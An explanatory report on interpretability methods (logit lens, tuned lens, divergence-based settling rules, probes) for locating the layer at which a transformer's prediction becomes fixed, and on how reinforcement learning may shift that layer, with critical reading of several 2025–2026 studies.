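# The layer at which a transformer's prediction becomes fixed, and what reinforcement learning does to it

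## What it means for a prediction to be committed at a layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. It does this through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, each of which changes the intermediate result a little. Researchers can turn the intermediate result after each layer into a provisional prediction. Several groups report that beyond some layer this prediction hardly differs from the final one, and they say the model has "committed" to its answer there. Whether they are all describing the same thing, and whether reinforcement learning changes the layer at which it happens, depends a good deal on how "committed" is defined.

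### From a prompt to probabilities

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chat systems. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for teaching how these models work, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in one version of Llama 3.1. A lookup table then assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies an eight-billion-parameter model in which each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

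Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text: for each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones (never the later ones), and then sums transformed copies of their vectors in proportion to the weights. The other part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it:

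h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, and the running sum h is called the residual stream. The attention term depends on the vectors at this and earlier positions after layer l−1, and the MLP term depends on the sum of the two terms before it. Modern models also normalise the vector, or rescale it to a standard size, before attention and before the MLP.

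After the last layer, L, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which yields one score (a logit) per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

logits = W · norm(h(L))

p(v) = exp(logit of v) / sum over all tokens u of exp(logit of u)

A token's probability relative to another's depends only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is 3 higher is about twenty times as probable, since exp(3) is roughly 20. The model makes a prediction at every position, but its prediction at the last position gives the next token of the text.

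*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits as a sum with one term for each attention head (each layer runs several in parallel), one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. Setting normalisation aside, every layer, including the last, therefore contributes directly to every token's score. A later layer changes the leading token whenever it raises a rival's score relative to the leader's by more than the leader's margin.

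### Three senses of "committed"

In the readout sense, a prediction is committed at a layer if the answer decoded there is already the final answer and stays so in all later layers. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines the settling layer as the earliest layer from which the top-ranked token stays the same through the last layer. This layer can be identified only after the full pass has run. Every prediction has a settling layer by definition, even if it is the last layer, so only its position is informative. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) also bases its claim that a model "commits" to an answer in a multiple-choice test on decoding from intermediate layers, averaged over many questions.

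The causal sense concerns what a particular internal state does. Lincroft and colleagues ran a model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". Copying one vector, the layer-20 state at the token "Tower", into the same layer of the Colosseum run was enough to make the model answer "Paris". But when they decoded that vector into vocabulary tokens, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, so the top token was not the answer the vector produced. The same difficulty appears in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which describes decoding intermediate layers as a way to see where the model commits, but later classes the method as correlational, not causal.

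The strongest sense of "committed", and probably the one most people understand by the word, is irreversibility, meaning that no later layer could overturn the answer.

The Colosseum prompt shows how a prediction can be committed in the readout sense without being irreversible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a 32-layer model "Rome" ranks first from layer 20 to the end. Its logit is 3 above that of "Paris" at layer 20, and the remaining twelve layers widen the lead to 5. By the readout test, the model committed at layer 20. But what those twelve layers added to the residual stream depended on the full vectors at this position and earlier ones, and the token ranking is only a rough summary of those vectors. If a few misleading sentences came before the prompt, the model might well reach layer 20 with the same decoded ranking and the same lead of 3, then lose that lead because attention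 in layer 25 adds a contribution that favours "Paris" by 4.

Late layers can change a model's prediction. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models saw misleading examples in their prompts. The accuracy of the decoded answer peaked at intermediate layers and then declined, so the later layers were discarding correct answers. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. At 77,950 text positions that were highly predictable by his measure, this MLP moved the correct next token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times, or about one position in seven overall. GPT-2 Small is tiny by present standards, and the final layer may matter less in a deeper model. However, Kulumba and colleagues studied a much larger model in which a planted trigger phrase switches the output from English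 to French, and they attribute about 63% of the phrase's effect to the last MLP.

In early layers, a token's lead is weak evidence that it will be the final prediction. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly 60 to 80% of early top guesses, many of them very common words, are replaced by the final layer. The rate falls with depth, which is evidence that predictions on ordinary text become more stable, but not that they become impossible to change.

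Irreversibility is also hard to define because a forward pass (one run through all the layers) is deterministic, so the prompt trivially fixes the output distribution before layer 1 runs. The claim that no later layer could overturn a prediction therefore needs a specified range of alternatives, such as other prompts that lead to the same decoded answer at that layer, or disturbances of the state up to a certain size. A study that tests no such alternatives shows only that the prediction was stable on the runs it recorded. This report uses "commitment layer" only as a general name, so each result needs to be stated with the test that defines the layer.

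### Layers are not tokens

Researchers also use "commitment" in a second sense, which is easy to confuse with the one above. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and commitment can also mean the point in that text where the answer becomes settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut such chains off after each sentence, forced the model to answer, and recorded its confidence. They define the boundary as the sentence that brings the largest single rise in confidence. Depending on the task, the boundary came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning tokens in one Gemma model and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

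Those percentages measure position in the text, not depth in the network. The model runs all its layers for every token it writes, so a chain of a thousand tokens takes a thousand forward passes, each with its own settling layer. A model could reach its answer early in the text while each token along the way settled at a late layer, or the reverse.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) separates whether a model can give the correct answer at some point in its reasoning from whether the answer remains correct at every later checkpoint. The same distinction applies across layers. A token may rank first at one layer, lose that rank and regain it later. In that case, a method that records the first layer where the token ranks first will report an earlier layer than a method that requires the token to stay first. From here on, commitment means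 commitment across layers within one forward pass.

### How far one prediction is from another

Tracking only the top token misses much of how a prediction changes, such as "Rome" rising from 60% at one layer to 90% at the final layer. Many studies therefore compare whole probability distributions, and two measures are common.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is the average, over tokens drawn from p, of the logarithm of how much more probable p makes the token than q does:

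KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens v of p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

The KL divergence of p from q is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose a layer's distribution is 60% "Rome" and 40% "Paris", and the final distribution is 90% "Rome" and 10% "Paris". The divergence of the layer from the final prediction is 0.31 nats, but in the opposite direction it is 0.23, so numbers from papers that use different orders are not comparable. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it grows very large when q gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under p. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* keeps only the highest-ranked tokens of each layer, so it assigns missing tokens a probability of one in a billion to keep the logarithm finite.

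The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both difficulties by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them:

JS(p ‖ q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½ (p + q)

Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the same value in either order and lies between 0 and log 2, about 0.69 nats (*Beyond Entropy*, 2026). In the example it is 0.06. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how late individual tokens settle, because it is symmetric and bounded. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) uses KL divergence from each layer's distribution to the same model's final one, which is the gap in its title.

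### What training changes

In pretraining, a model first learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues with next-token prediction, but on chosen examples such as instructions paired with good replies. Preference optimisation uses judgments of which of two replies to the same prompt is better. It makes the better reply more probable relative to the other, either directly or through a separate model trained to score replies.

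LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, belongs to a different category. It restricts the form of the change and can accompany any of these objectives. The original weight matrix W0 stays frozen and training adjusts only two thin matrices A and B, so that the model behaves as if its weights were

W = W0 + A·B

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Because this constrains the update, a layer that did not change under LoRA might still change if all the weights were trained.

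In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that pass an automatic check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers among the possible verifiers. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Maximising expected reward then means maximising the probability that a single sampled answer passes, as *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) explains.

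GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

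Such training could affect the final prediction, or how the model reaches it, in several ways. The most obvious effect is to make the model more confident. Under a right-or-wrong reward, a model that gives the correct answer 60% of the time earns more by giving it 99% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that the objective can concentrate most of the probability on single outputs, and that it rewards guessing when the model is unsure. Greater confidence alone can change a layer measurement. If the layer from the earlier example stays at 60% "Rome" and 40% "Paris" while training raises the final prediction from 90% to 99% "Rome", the KL divergence between the two rises from 0.31 to 1.18 nats. The layer then looks much further from the final prediction, even though the layer itself hasn't changed.

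Training can also change which answer the model picks. Much of the debate about RLVR is over whether it adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, and the usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The text calls the result decisive, which seems strong for a drop of about one problem in thirty. But the pattern is familiar. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) starts from it and derives conditions, within a simplified model of solution strategies, under which a gain in pass@1 must lower pass@k at large k. Neither result shows where in the network the change happens, and the trained model may be using the same layers as before to pick a different answer.

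The reward in RLVR depends only on the finished text, so the objective doesn't favor fixing a prediction at any particular layer, though the updates can change every layer. A trained model might therefore give the same answer with the same confidence, but with the prediction becoming fixed five layers earlier or later, and no test of its outputs would reveal the difference. Zhou argues that post-training in general should be treated as changing how a prediction develops across layers as well as the final prediction, and compares models at positions where their final confidence matches, so that higher final confidence isn't mistaken for later commitment.

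## Reading the prediction at each layer

To locate a settling layer, researchers need a readout and a settling rule. The readout turns the residual stream at each layer into probabilities over tokens, and the settling rule specifies how close the readout must be to the final prediction to count as fixed. Either choice can change the reported layer substantially, even for the same model and text.

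### The logit lens

The simplest readout comes from a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*, who applied GPT-2's own output step to its intermediate layers and called the method the logit lens:

p(l) = softmax( W · norm(h(l)) )

The final prediction has the same formula with h(L) in place of h(l), so the logit lens shows what the model would predict if the layers after layer l added nothing to the residual stream.

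In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the decoded predictions mostly made sense. The earliest layers gave either nonsense or crude guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's final top prediction usually ranked high, and the distributions then approached the final one fairly smoothly. In a passage containing "autoregressive", some layers continued "aut" as "autoreceptor" before later layers predicted the right ending.

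The architecture doesn't guarantee that the output step can read intermediate vectors. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the output step would then turn the intermediate ones into gibberish. The explanation in *interpreting GPT* is that layers which only add to a running sum have little reason to change its coordinates. GPT-2's training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

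In one example from the post, the prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to the last word, so the model only had to copy. GPT-2 did predict "plasma", but the word ranked poorly in the readout until the last few layers. The model must have kept the word available in some form that the output step doesn't pick up. A late settling layer can therefore mean that the model retrieved an answer late, even if the task was easy.

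### The tuned lens

The logit lens works much worse on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible next token.

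They also measured how far the readout favours certain tokens regardless of context. For each layer, they averaged the decoded probability of every vocabulary token over a large body of text, then compared these averages with the final layer's. The KL divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

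Part of the logit lens's error comes from setting the later layers' contribution to zero. Suppose the later layers always lower the logit of "the" by 4. The logit lens will then overestimate that logit at every earlier layer, because it leaves out the reduction. Adding a constant vector b to the state fixes this.

Representations also drift with depth, so that the same feature may lie along different directions at different layers. A few dimensions with very large values can appear partway up as well. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics. A matrix A, which re-expresses the vector in the coordinates the last layer uses, corrects for the drift. With both corrections, the tuned lens is

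q(l) = softmax( W · norm(A_l · h(l) + b_l) )

Each layer has its own A and b, while the model itself stays frozen. Training chooses them to minimise

average over text of KL( p(L) ‖ q(l) )

where p(L) is the model's final distribution. The target is the model's own output and not the word that really comes next, so the lens gains nothing by learning facts about language that the model doesn't express. Training starts from the plain logit lens (A as the identity matrix) and takes only 250 steps.

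The tuned lens came much closer to the final predictions and showed far less bias. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions in the residual stream that most influence the lens and deleted them from the model's own states. Deleting them tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, which is some evidence that the lens doesn't rely on features the model doesn't use.

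However, the correction changes what "the prediction at layer l" means. A and b approximate the average effect of the later layers, so the tuned lens decodes what the final answer will probably be, given the state at layer l. The logit lens decodes only what the state already represents in output coordinates. If the later layers always convert a stored fact into a token score in the same linear way, the tuned lens will show the answer before the conversion and the logit lens only after it. The tuned lens should therefore give earlier settling layers, and its values can't be compared directly with those from the logit lens.

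Studies that compare a model before and after training must also choose whether to use one lens for both versions or train a new one for each. Belrose and colleagues took a lens trained on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The KL divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna, and on a set of conversations they found no significant difference. This gives some support for using one lens for both versions, but it covers only one pair of models, and Vicuna was trained on example conversations, not by reinforcement learning.

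### From a readout to a settling layer

The most common choice is the stable top-1 rule, under which the top token must stay the same from the settling layer to the last layer. This is the definition of the settling layer given earlier.

A distance rule uses the whole distribution. Chen and colleagues compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer and the final one, and take the first layer at which it falls to a threshold g:

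D(l) = JS( p(L) ‖ p(l) )

settling layer = the smallest l with D(l) ≤ g

They set g to 0.5 and label a token "deep-thinking" if its settling layer is at or beyond 85% of the model's depth. In a 36-layer model, that means layer 31 or later.

A small example shows how far the rules can differ. A model has eight layers and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. Token B leads in layers 1 to 3. The later readouts are shown below, except for layer 7, whose readout is closer to the final distribution than layer 6's.

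| Layer | A | B | C | Divergence from layer 8, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.215 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.118 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |

The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits, using base-2 logarithms. For layer 5, the midpoint is (0.725, 0.175, 0.10). The KL divergence from the midpoint is 0.136 bits for the final layer and 0.101 bits for layer 5, and their average is 0.118 bits after rounding.

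For the same readouts, the top-1 rule gives layer 4, although A leads B there by only two percentage points. A threshold of 0.15 bits gives layer 5, and one of 0.05 bits gives layer 6.

With a loose threshold, the settling layer can come before the top token matches the final prediction. If layer 3's readout were (0.30, 0.45, 0.25), B would be the top token, yet the divergence from the final distribution would be 0.30 bits, well below the threshold of 0.5. This probably happens less often with a real vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because early readouts tend to favour quite different tokens, so the divergence starts near its maximum of 1 bit.

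Chen and colleagues describe their rule as a strict notion of settling, but it ignores what happens after the first crossing. Suppose layer 2 in the example had matched layer 5, before B took over again at layer 3. With a threshold of 0.15 bits, their rule would return layer 2. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, require the divergence to stay below the threshold at every later layer, so their rule would return layer 5.

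Yauw and colleagues also apply the model's final normalisation before the unembedding, which the formula in Chen and colleagues omits. The scale of the logits strongly affects a distance rule, because doubling them all turns a 60–40 split into roughly 69–31 without changing the top token.

Lower-ranked tokens settle too, and according to *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Lioubashevski and colleagues reported in 2025 that the top-ranked tokens settle in order of rank, starting with the first. In the example, all three ranks settle at layer 4. If B and C had swapped places at layer 4 only, the top token would still have settled there, but the second-ranked token would have settled at layer 5. *Dancing Tokens* adds an earlier stage, around the middle of the stack, in which the decoded distribution concentrates on a few candidates before the top token settles. On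 this account, the top-1 rule marks a point partway through the process, when the order of the other candidates can still change.

Settling rules of this kind assign a layer to each prediction, while the hard decision layer comes from ranks averaged over many test questions.

### Trained probes

A probe is a small model that learns its own output map to predict one chosen quantity from an internal state. The tuned lens is also trained, but it keeps the transformer's unembedding and is trained to reproduce the transformer's whole output distribution.

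Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, simple questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write several lines first and state its verdict only at the end. At each token before the verdict they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P is the probability that the model would assign to a "yes" or "no" verdict from that point in the text. Their main result concerns commitment over tokens: δ came to favour the eventual verdict for good some 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, on average. But they also tested at which layer a linear probe could best recover δ from the residual stream:

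predicted δ = w_l · h(l) + c_l

They fitted the weights separately for each of the 36 layers using ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Recovery was best in a broad band around layers 20 to 22. At layer 21, the predicted and actual values correlated at about 0.93 to 0.96 in three versions of the task.

In that band, δ is easiest to extract linearly, averaged over many states. The regression doesn't give the layer at which any single prediction settles, so it doesn't show that the verdict becomes fixed there. Recovery is weaker after layer 22, possibly because the last layers at those positions have to predict the next word of the explanation, with the verdict often many tokens away, and so devote less of their representation to the verdict. The weaker recovery therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost the answer.

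The probes also depended on the prompt's wording. A probe trained on other versions of the task reached a correlation of only about 0.38 to 0.44 on a reworded prompt, although one trained on all versions together did well. The information was present in each case, but not along a common direction. When Zhang and colleagues altered the residual stream directly, δ changed only slightly and the generated answers did not reliably flip.

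### Where tokens settle

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* reports the broadest of these measurements for ordinary text generation. It applies the logit lens and the stable top-1 rule to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. In five of the six, more than half of the tokens settle in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranges from 33% in the base model Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, where the median settling depth is 0.87, or layer 21 of 24.

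The only base model in the group has the lowest share, and the other five have had post-training. This comparison isn't enough to show that post-training delays settling. The text came from nine prompts without the chat formatting that post-trained models usually receive, and the models always generated the most probable token, which encourages loops. In one run of 2,048 tokens, the base model used only 45 distinct ones. The models looped to different degrees, and predictions inside a loop may well settle at different layers from those in normal prose.

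The settling layer also depends on the kind of token. Chen and colleagues plotted the divergence at every layer for one gpt-oss-120B answer to a science question. Function words and stock phrases converged early. Tokens after an operator such as "+" or "=" and the answer, "13", converged only in the deeper layers. After its first appearance, "13" began to surface at earlier layers. A model's average settling depth therefore depends on what it writes as well as how it computes, and two models that write different texts will differ in average depth for that reason alone.

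### What late settling predicts

To summarise a whole answer, Chen and colleagues use the deep-thinking ratio:

deep-thinking ratio = number of deep-thinking tokens / number of tokens

They tested it on eight model configurations and four benchmarks of competition mathematics and graduate-level science, with 25 sampled answers per question. For each combination, they sorted the answers by ratio into five equal groups and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The correlation was positive in 30 of 32 cases and averaged 0.69. The average correlation was −0.59 for answer length and 0.61 for the best of several confidence measures. Averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individual answers, so the ratio will be much worse at separating individual right answers from wrong ones than one would expect from a correlation of 0.69.

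The ratio can also help choose among answers to the same question. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues drew 48 answers, computed the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120B scored 94.7% this way, against 92.7% for a vote over all 48 answers. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is less than one problem on average. Generating half as many full answers halves the computation under any selection rule. Still, selecting by the model's confidence gave 87.3% with similar computation, which suggests that the ratio carries some information that confidence doesn't.

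In the same data, gpt-oss-120B was more accurate at higher reasoning settings, but its deep-thinking ratio was lower. The low, medium and high settings differ only in the system prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning spreads the work over more tokens, so that each needs less revision in the late layers. They also point to the larger denominator, but adding tokens lowers the ratio only if those tokens settle earlier than the rest. They warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or modes. Training that changes how much a model writes could also shift the ratio without changing how the network processes a given token.

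For single answers to multiple-choice questions, the evidence points weakly in the opposite direction. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied the tuned lens to five models on 11 datasets to test whether wrong answers settle later than right ones. They mostly do, but the effect is small. Of the 85 correlations in the results table, 81 are positive, 58 are below 0.3 and the largest is 0.48. (The text reports 97% positive and 80% below 0.3, but the table gives 95% and 68%.) The probability of the chosen letter jumps at about the same layer for right and wrong answers.

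Kim and colleagues also suggest that more capable models may adapt their use of depth to uncertainty. In two of the five models, the gap between wrong and right answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model did well. The larger models showed no significant trend, though we would expect one if the suggestion were right.

So late settling correlates with right answers in one study and with wrong answers in the other. These results need not conflict. Chen and colleagues average over all the tokens in a long chain of reasoning, where a high ratio may mean that the text contains more calculation and less padding. Kim and colleagues look at one answer letter, where a late layer may mean that the options were close. A later settling layer is therefore not, by itself, a sign of either more careful reasoning or doubt.

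### How readouts mislead

The choice of distance measure can reverse a finding. Chen and colleagues recomputed the deep-thinking ratio for gpt-oss-120B with KL divergence instead of Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its correlation with accuracy went from 0.87 to −0.70 on AIME 2025 and from 0.90 to 0.41 on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. They attribute this to the asymmetry and numerical instability of KL divergence, which is plausible, but they also kept the threshold at 0.5 even though KL divergence has a different scale. In the worked example, layer 5 is 0.12 bits from the final distribution by Jensen–Shannon divergence and 0.42 bits by KL(final ‖ layer 5). Keeping the same threshold therefore changed how strict the rule was.

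On one science benchmark with gpt-oss-20B, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 flattened the relation between the ratio and accuracy. Moving the 85% boundary for "deep" had less effect, mainly shifting the ratios up or down.

Deep-thinking tokens may also be too common for the label to be useful. Yauw and colleagues applied the threshold of 0.5 and the 85% boundary to three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that such tokens are too frequent to single out important steps. In the two sample outputs from gpt-oss-120B that Chen and colleagues print, only 14% and 19% of tokens qualify. The difference could come from the models, from the rule that the readout must stay below the threshold, or from the normalisation.

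Yauw and colleagues also picked out tokens whose final states carried an unusually large amount of information about the correct answer, and found that about 82% of these were deep-thinking tokens. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tokens are deep-thinking tokens. If the share were 80%, a random selection of tokens would contain nearly the same percentage.

Patterns found in one model family may be absent in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) examined DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the final layer's readout with an earlier layer's. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually across layers, so that the change between the two readouts favours true answers. Its developers had tested it on the first Llama models. In the replication, it raised Llama 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions,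 from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B, and it lowered Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 44% to 39%.

Da Silva and colleagues found that the curves of logit-lens probabilities had different shapes in different models. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers started to rise at the same layer, much as Kim and colleagues found, so a contrast with the layers before the rise can do little to tell the two answers apart.

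A more basic problem is that any rule based on distance from the final prediction guarantees convergence. Every prediction has a settling layer by definition, and every divergence curve ends at zero, whatever the earlier layers do. Even random layers would appear to converge gradually. If each of L layers added an independent random vector of the same typical length, the cosine similarity between the state after layer l and the final state would be about √(l/L), which is already 0.87 three quarters of the way through the network.

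Predictions would often settle late even if each layer's update were random. Suppose that only two tokens compete and that each layer shifts the gap between their logits by an independent random amount, as likely up as down. The arcsine law, a standard result on random walks, then gives a one-in-three chance that the last change of leader falls in the final quarter of the layers. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* reports the same proportion for Llama 3.1 8B. The match is presumably a coincidence, since real layers don't add random vectors and thousands of tokens compete. But more competitors, or larger updates in the last layers, would raise the proportion expected by chance, so a large share of late-settling tokens isn't by itself evidence that the late layers are doing difficult work.

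Comparing two models by settling layer or convergence gap has the same problem, because each model's curve ends at its own final prediction.

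## Multiple-choice tests of a fixed decision layer

Aravindan and Kejriwal looked for one settling layer shared by every question a model answers, rather than a separate one for each prediction. In their multiple-choice tests, the model must reply with a single letter, so only a few tokens are possible answers. They report that in four open models, the ranking of the options changes abruptly at one layer, which they call the hard decision layer, and then stays mostly stable.

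### How the layer is defined

The models are the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 4B and IBM's Granite 3.3 2B. Each answered 100 randomly chosen questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (science questions that require combining facts), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). If a question had more than four options, Aravindan and Kejriwal kept the correct one and three others. They requested only the letter and ended the prompt with an opening bracket, so the next token should be the answer.

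At that last position, they applied the logit lens to every layer and ranked the four letters by logit, with 1 for the highest. They then averaged, over all questions, the rank of the option that the model finally chooses, whether or not it is correct:

r(l) = average rank at layer l of the finally chosen option

If the readout contained no information about the choice, r would be about 2.5. At the last layer it is 1 by definition. The hard decision layer is where r falls most in a single step:

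hard decision layer = the l that maximises r(l−1) − r(l)

The paper's formula reverses the two terms. It maximises r(l) − r(l−1), which would select the layer where the chosen option's position worsens most. If r were 2.4, 2.5, 1.1 and 1.0 over four layers, the printed formula would give layer 2, but the paper's description (the "steepest drop") gives layer 3.

The ranks compare the four letters only with one another, so a letter can rank first while many other tokens have higher logits. Aravindan and Kejriwal also note that they don't count other ways of writing the same answer, such as "b" or "second".

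### What happens at the layer

Accuracy in the table is the share of questions for which the correct letter ranks above the other three.

| Model | Dataset | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy at layer | Final accuracy | Mean rank before | Mean rank at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (32 layers) | QASC | 18 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.35 | 1.42 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 18 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 2.72 | 1.97 |
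| | CommonsenseQA | 18 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.54 | 1.52 |
| | SuperGPQA | 23 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.11 | 1.58 |
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | QASC | 20 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.86 | 1.32 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 20 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 20 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.97 | 1.36 |
| | SuperGPQA | 20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 2.08 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 4B (36 layers) | QASC | 25 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.31 | 1.04 |
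| | MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42 | 1.01 |
| | SuperGPQA | 25 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 2.22 | 1.05 |
| Granite 2B (40 layers) | QASC | 32 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 32 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 2.54 | 1.90 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 32 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| | SuperGPQA | 33 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 2.12 | 1.74 |

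Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the layer as fixed for each model. It is the same on every dataset for two of the four models, but for Llama and Granite it changes on SuperGPQA.

The evidence for a special layer is that the steepest steps are large and mostly recur at the same layer on different datasets. There would always be a steepest step, because r has to fall from about 2.5 to 1, but an even fall over Llama's 32 layers would lower r by only about 0.05 per layer. The steps in the table are 0.53 to 1.02 in Llama and 1.17 to 1.43 in Qwen. The shared jump that Kim and colleagues saw for right and wrong answers is further evidence for a special layer.

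The largest jump in accuracy is Qwen's on CommonsenseQA, from 0.26, about what guessing would give, to 0.87. Mistral's accuracy on that dataset is already 0.45 before the layer, so part of its choice forms earlier.

The paper's captions define these accuracies inconsistently. In one caption, they are averages over all the layers before the hard decision layer, or over all the layers from it onward. In another, some of the same numbers are values for single layers. The single-layer reading seems more natural because the ranks listed next to the accuracies are single-layer values. If the accuracies are averages, accuracy at the hard decision layer itself is probably lower than the table suggests in cases where it keeps rising in later layers.

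### Is the answer settled there?

In Qwen, the option the model finally chooses already ranks first at layer 25 on 99 of the 100 CommonsenseQA questions, 96 for both QASC and SuperGPQA, and 93 for MMLU-Pro. These counts can be worked out from the means and standard deviations of the ranks given in the paper. Qwen gets only 41% of the SuperGPQA questions right, so its wrong answers are usually fixed by that layer too.

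Llama's accuracy, by contrast, rises by another 0.14 to 0.17 after layer 18 on three of the datasets. On MMLU-Pro, the final option's mean rank at that layer is still 1.97, and the same calculation shows that this option leads on only 39 to 53 of the 100 questions. Llama's leading option therefore changes on roughly half of the questions after the layer where its prediction is supposedly fixed. On SuperGPQA, its accuracy falls from 0.41 at that layer to 0.32 at the end. With 100 questions, the standard error is nearly 5 points, so the final score isn't clearly better than guessing.

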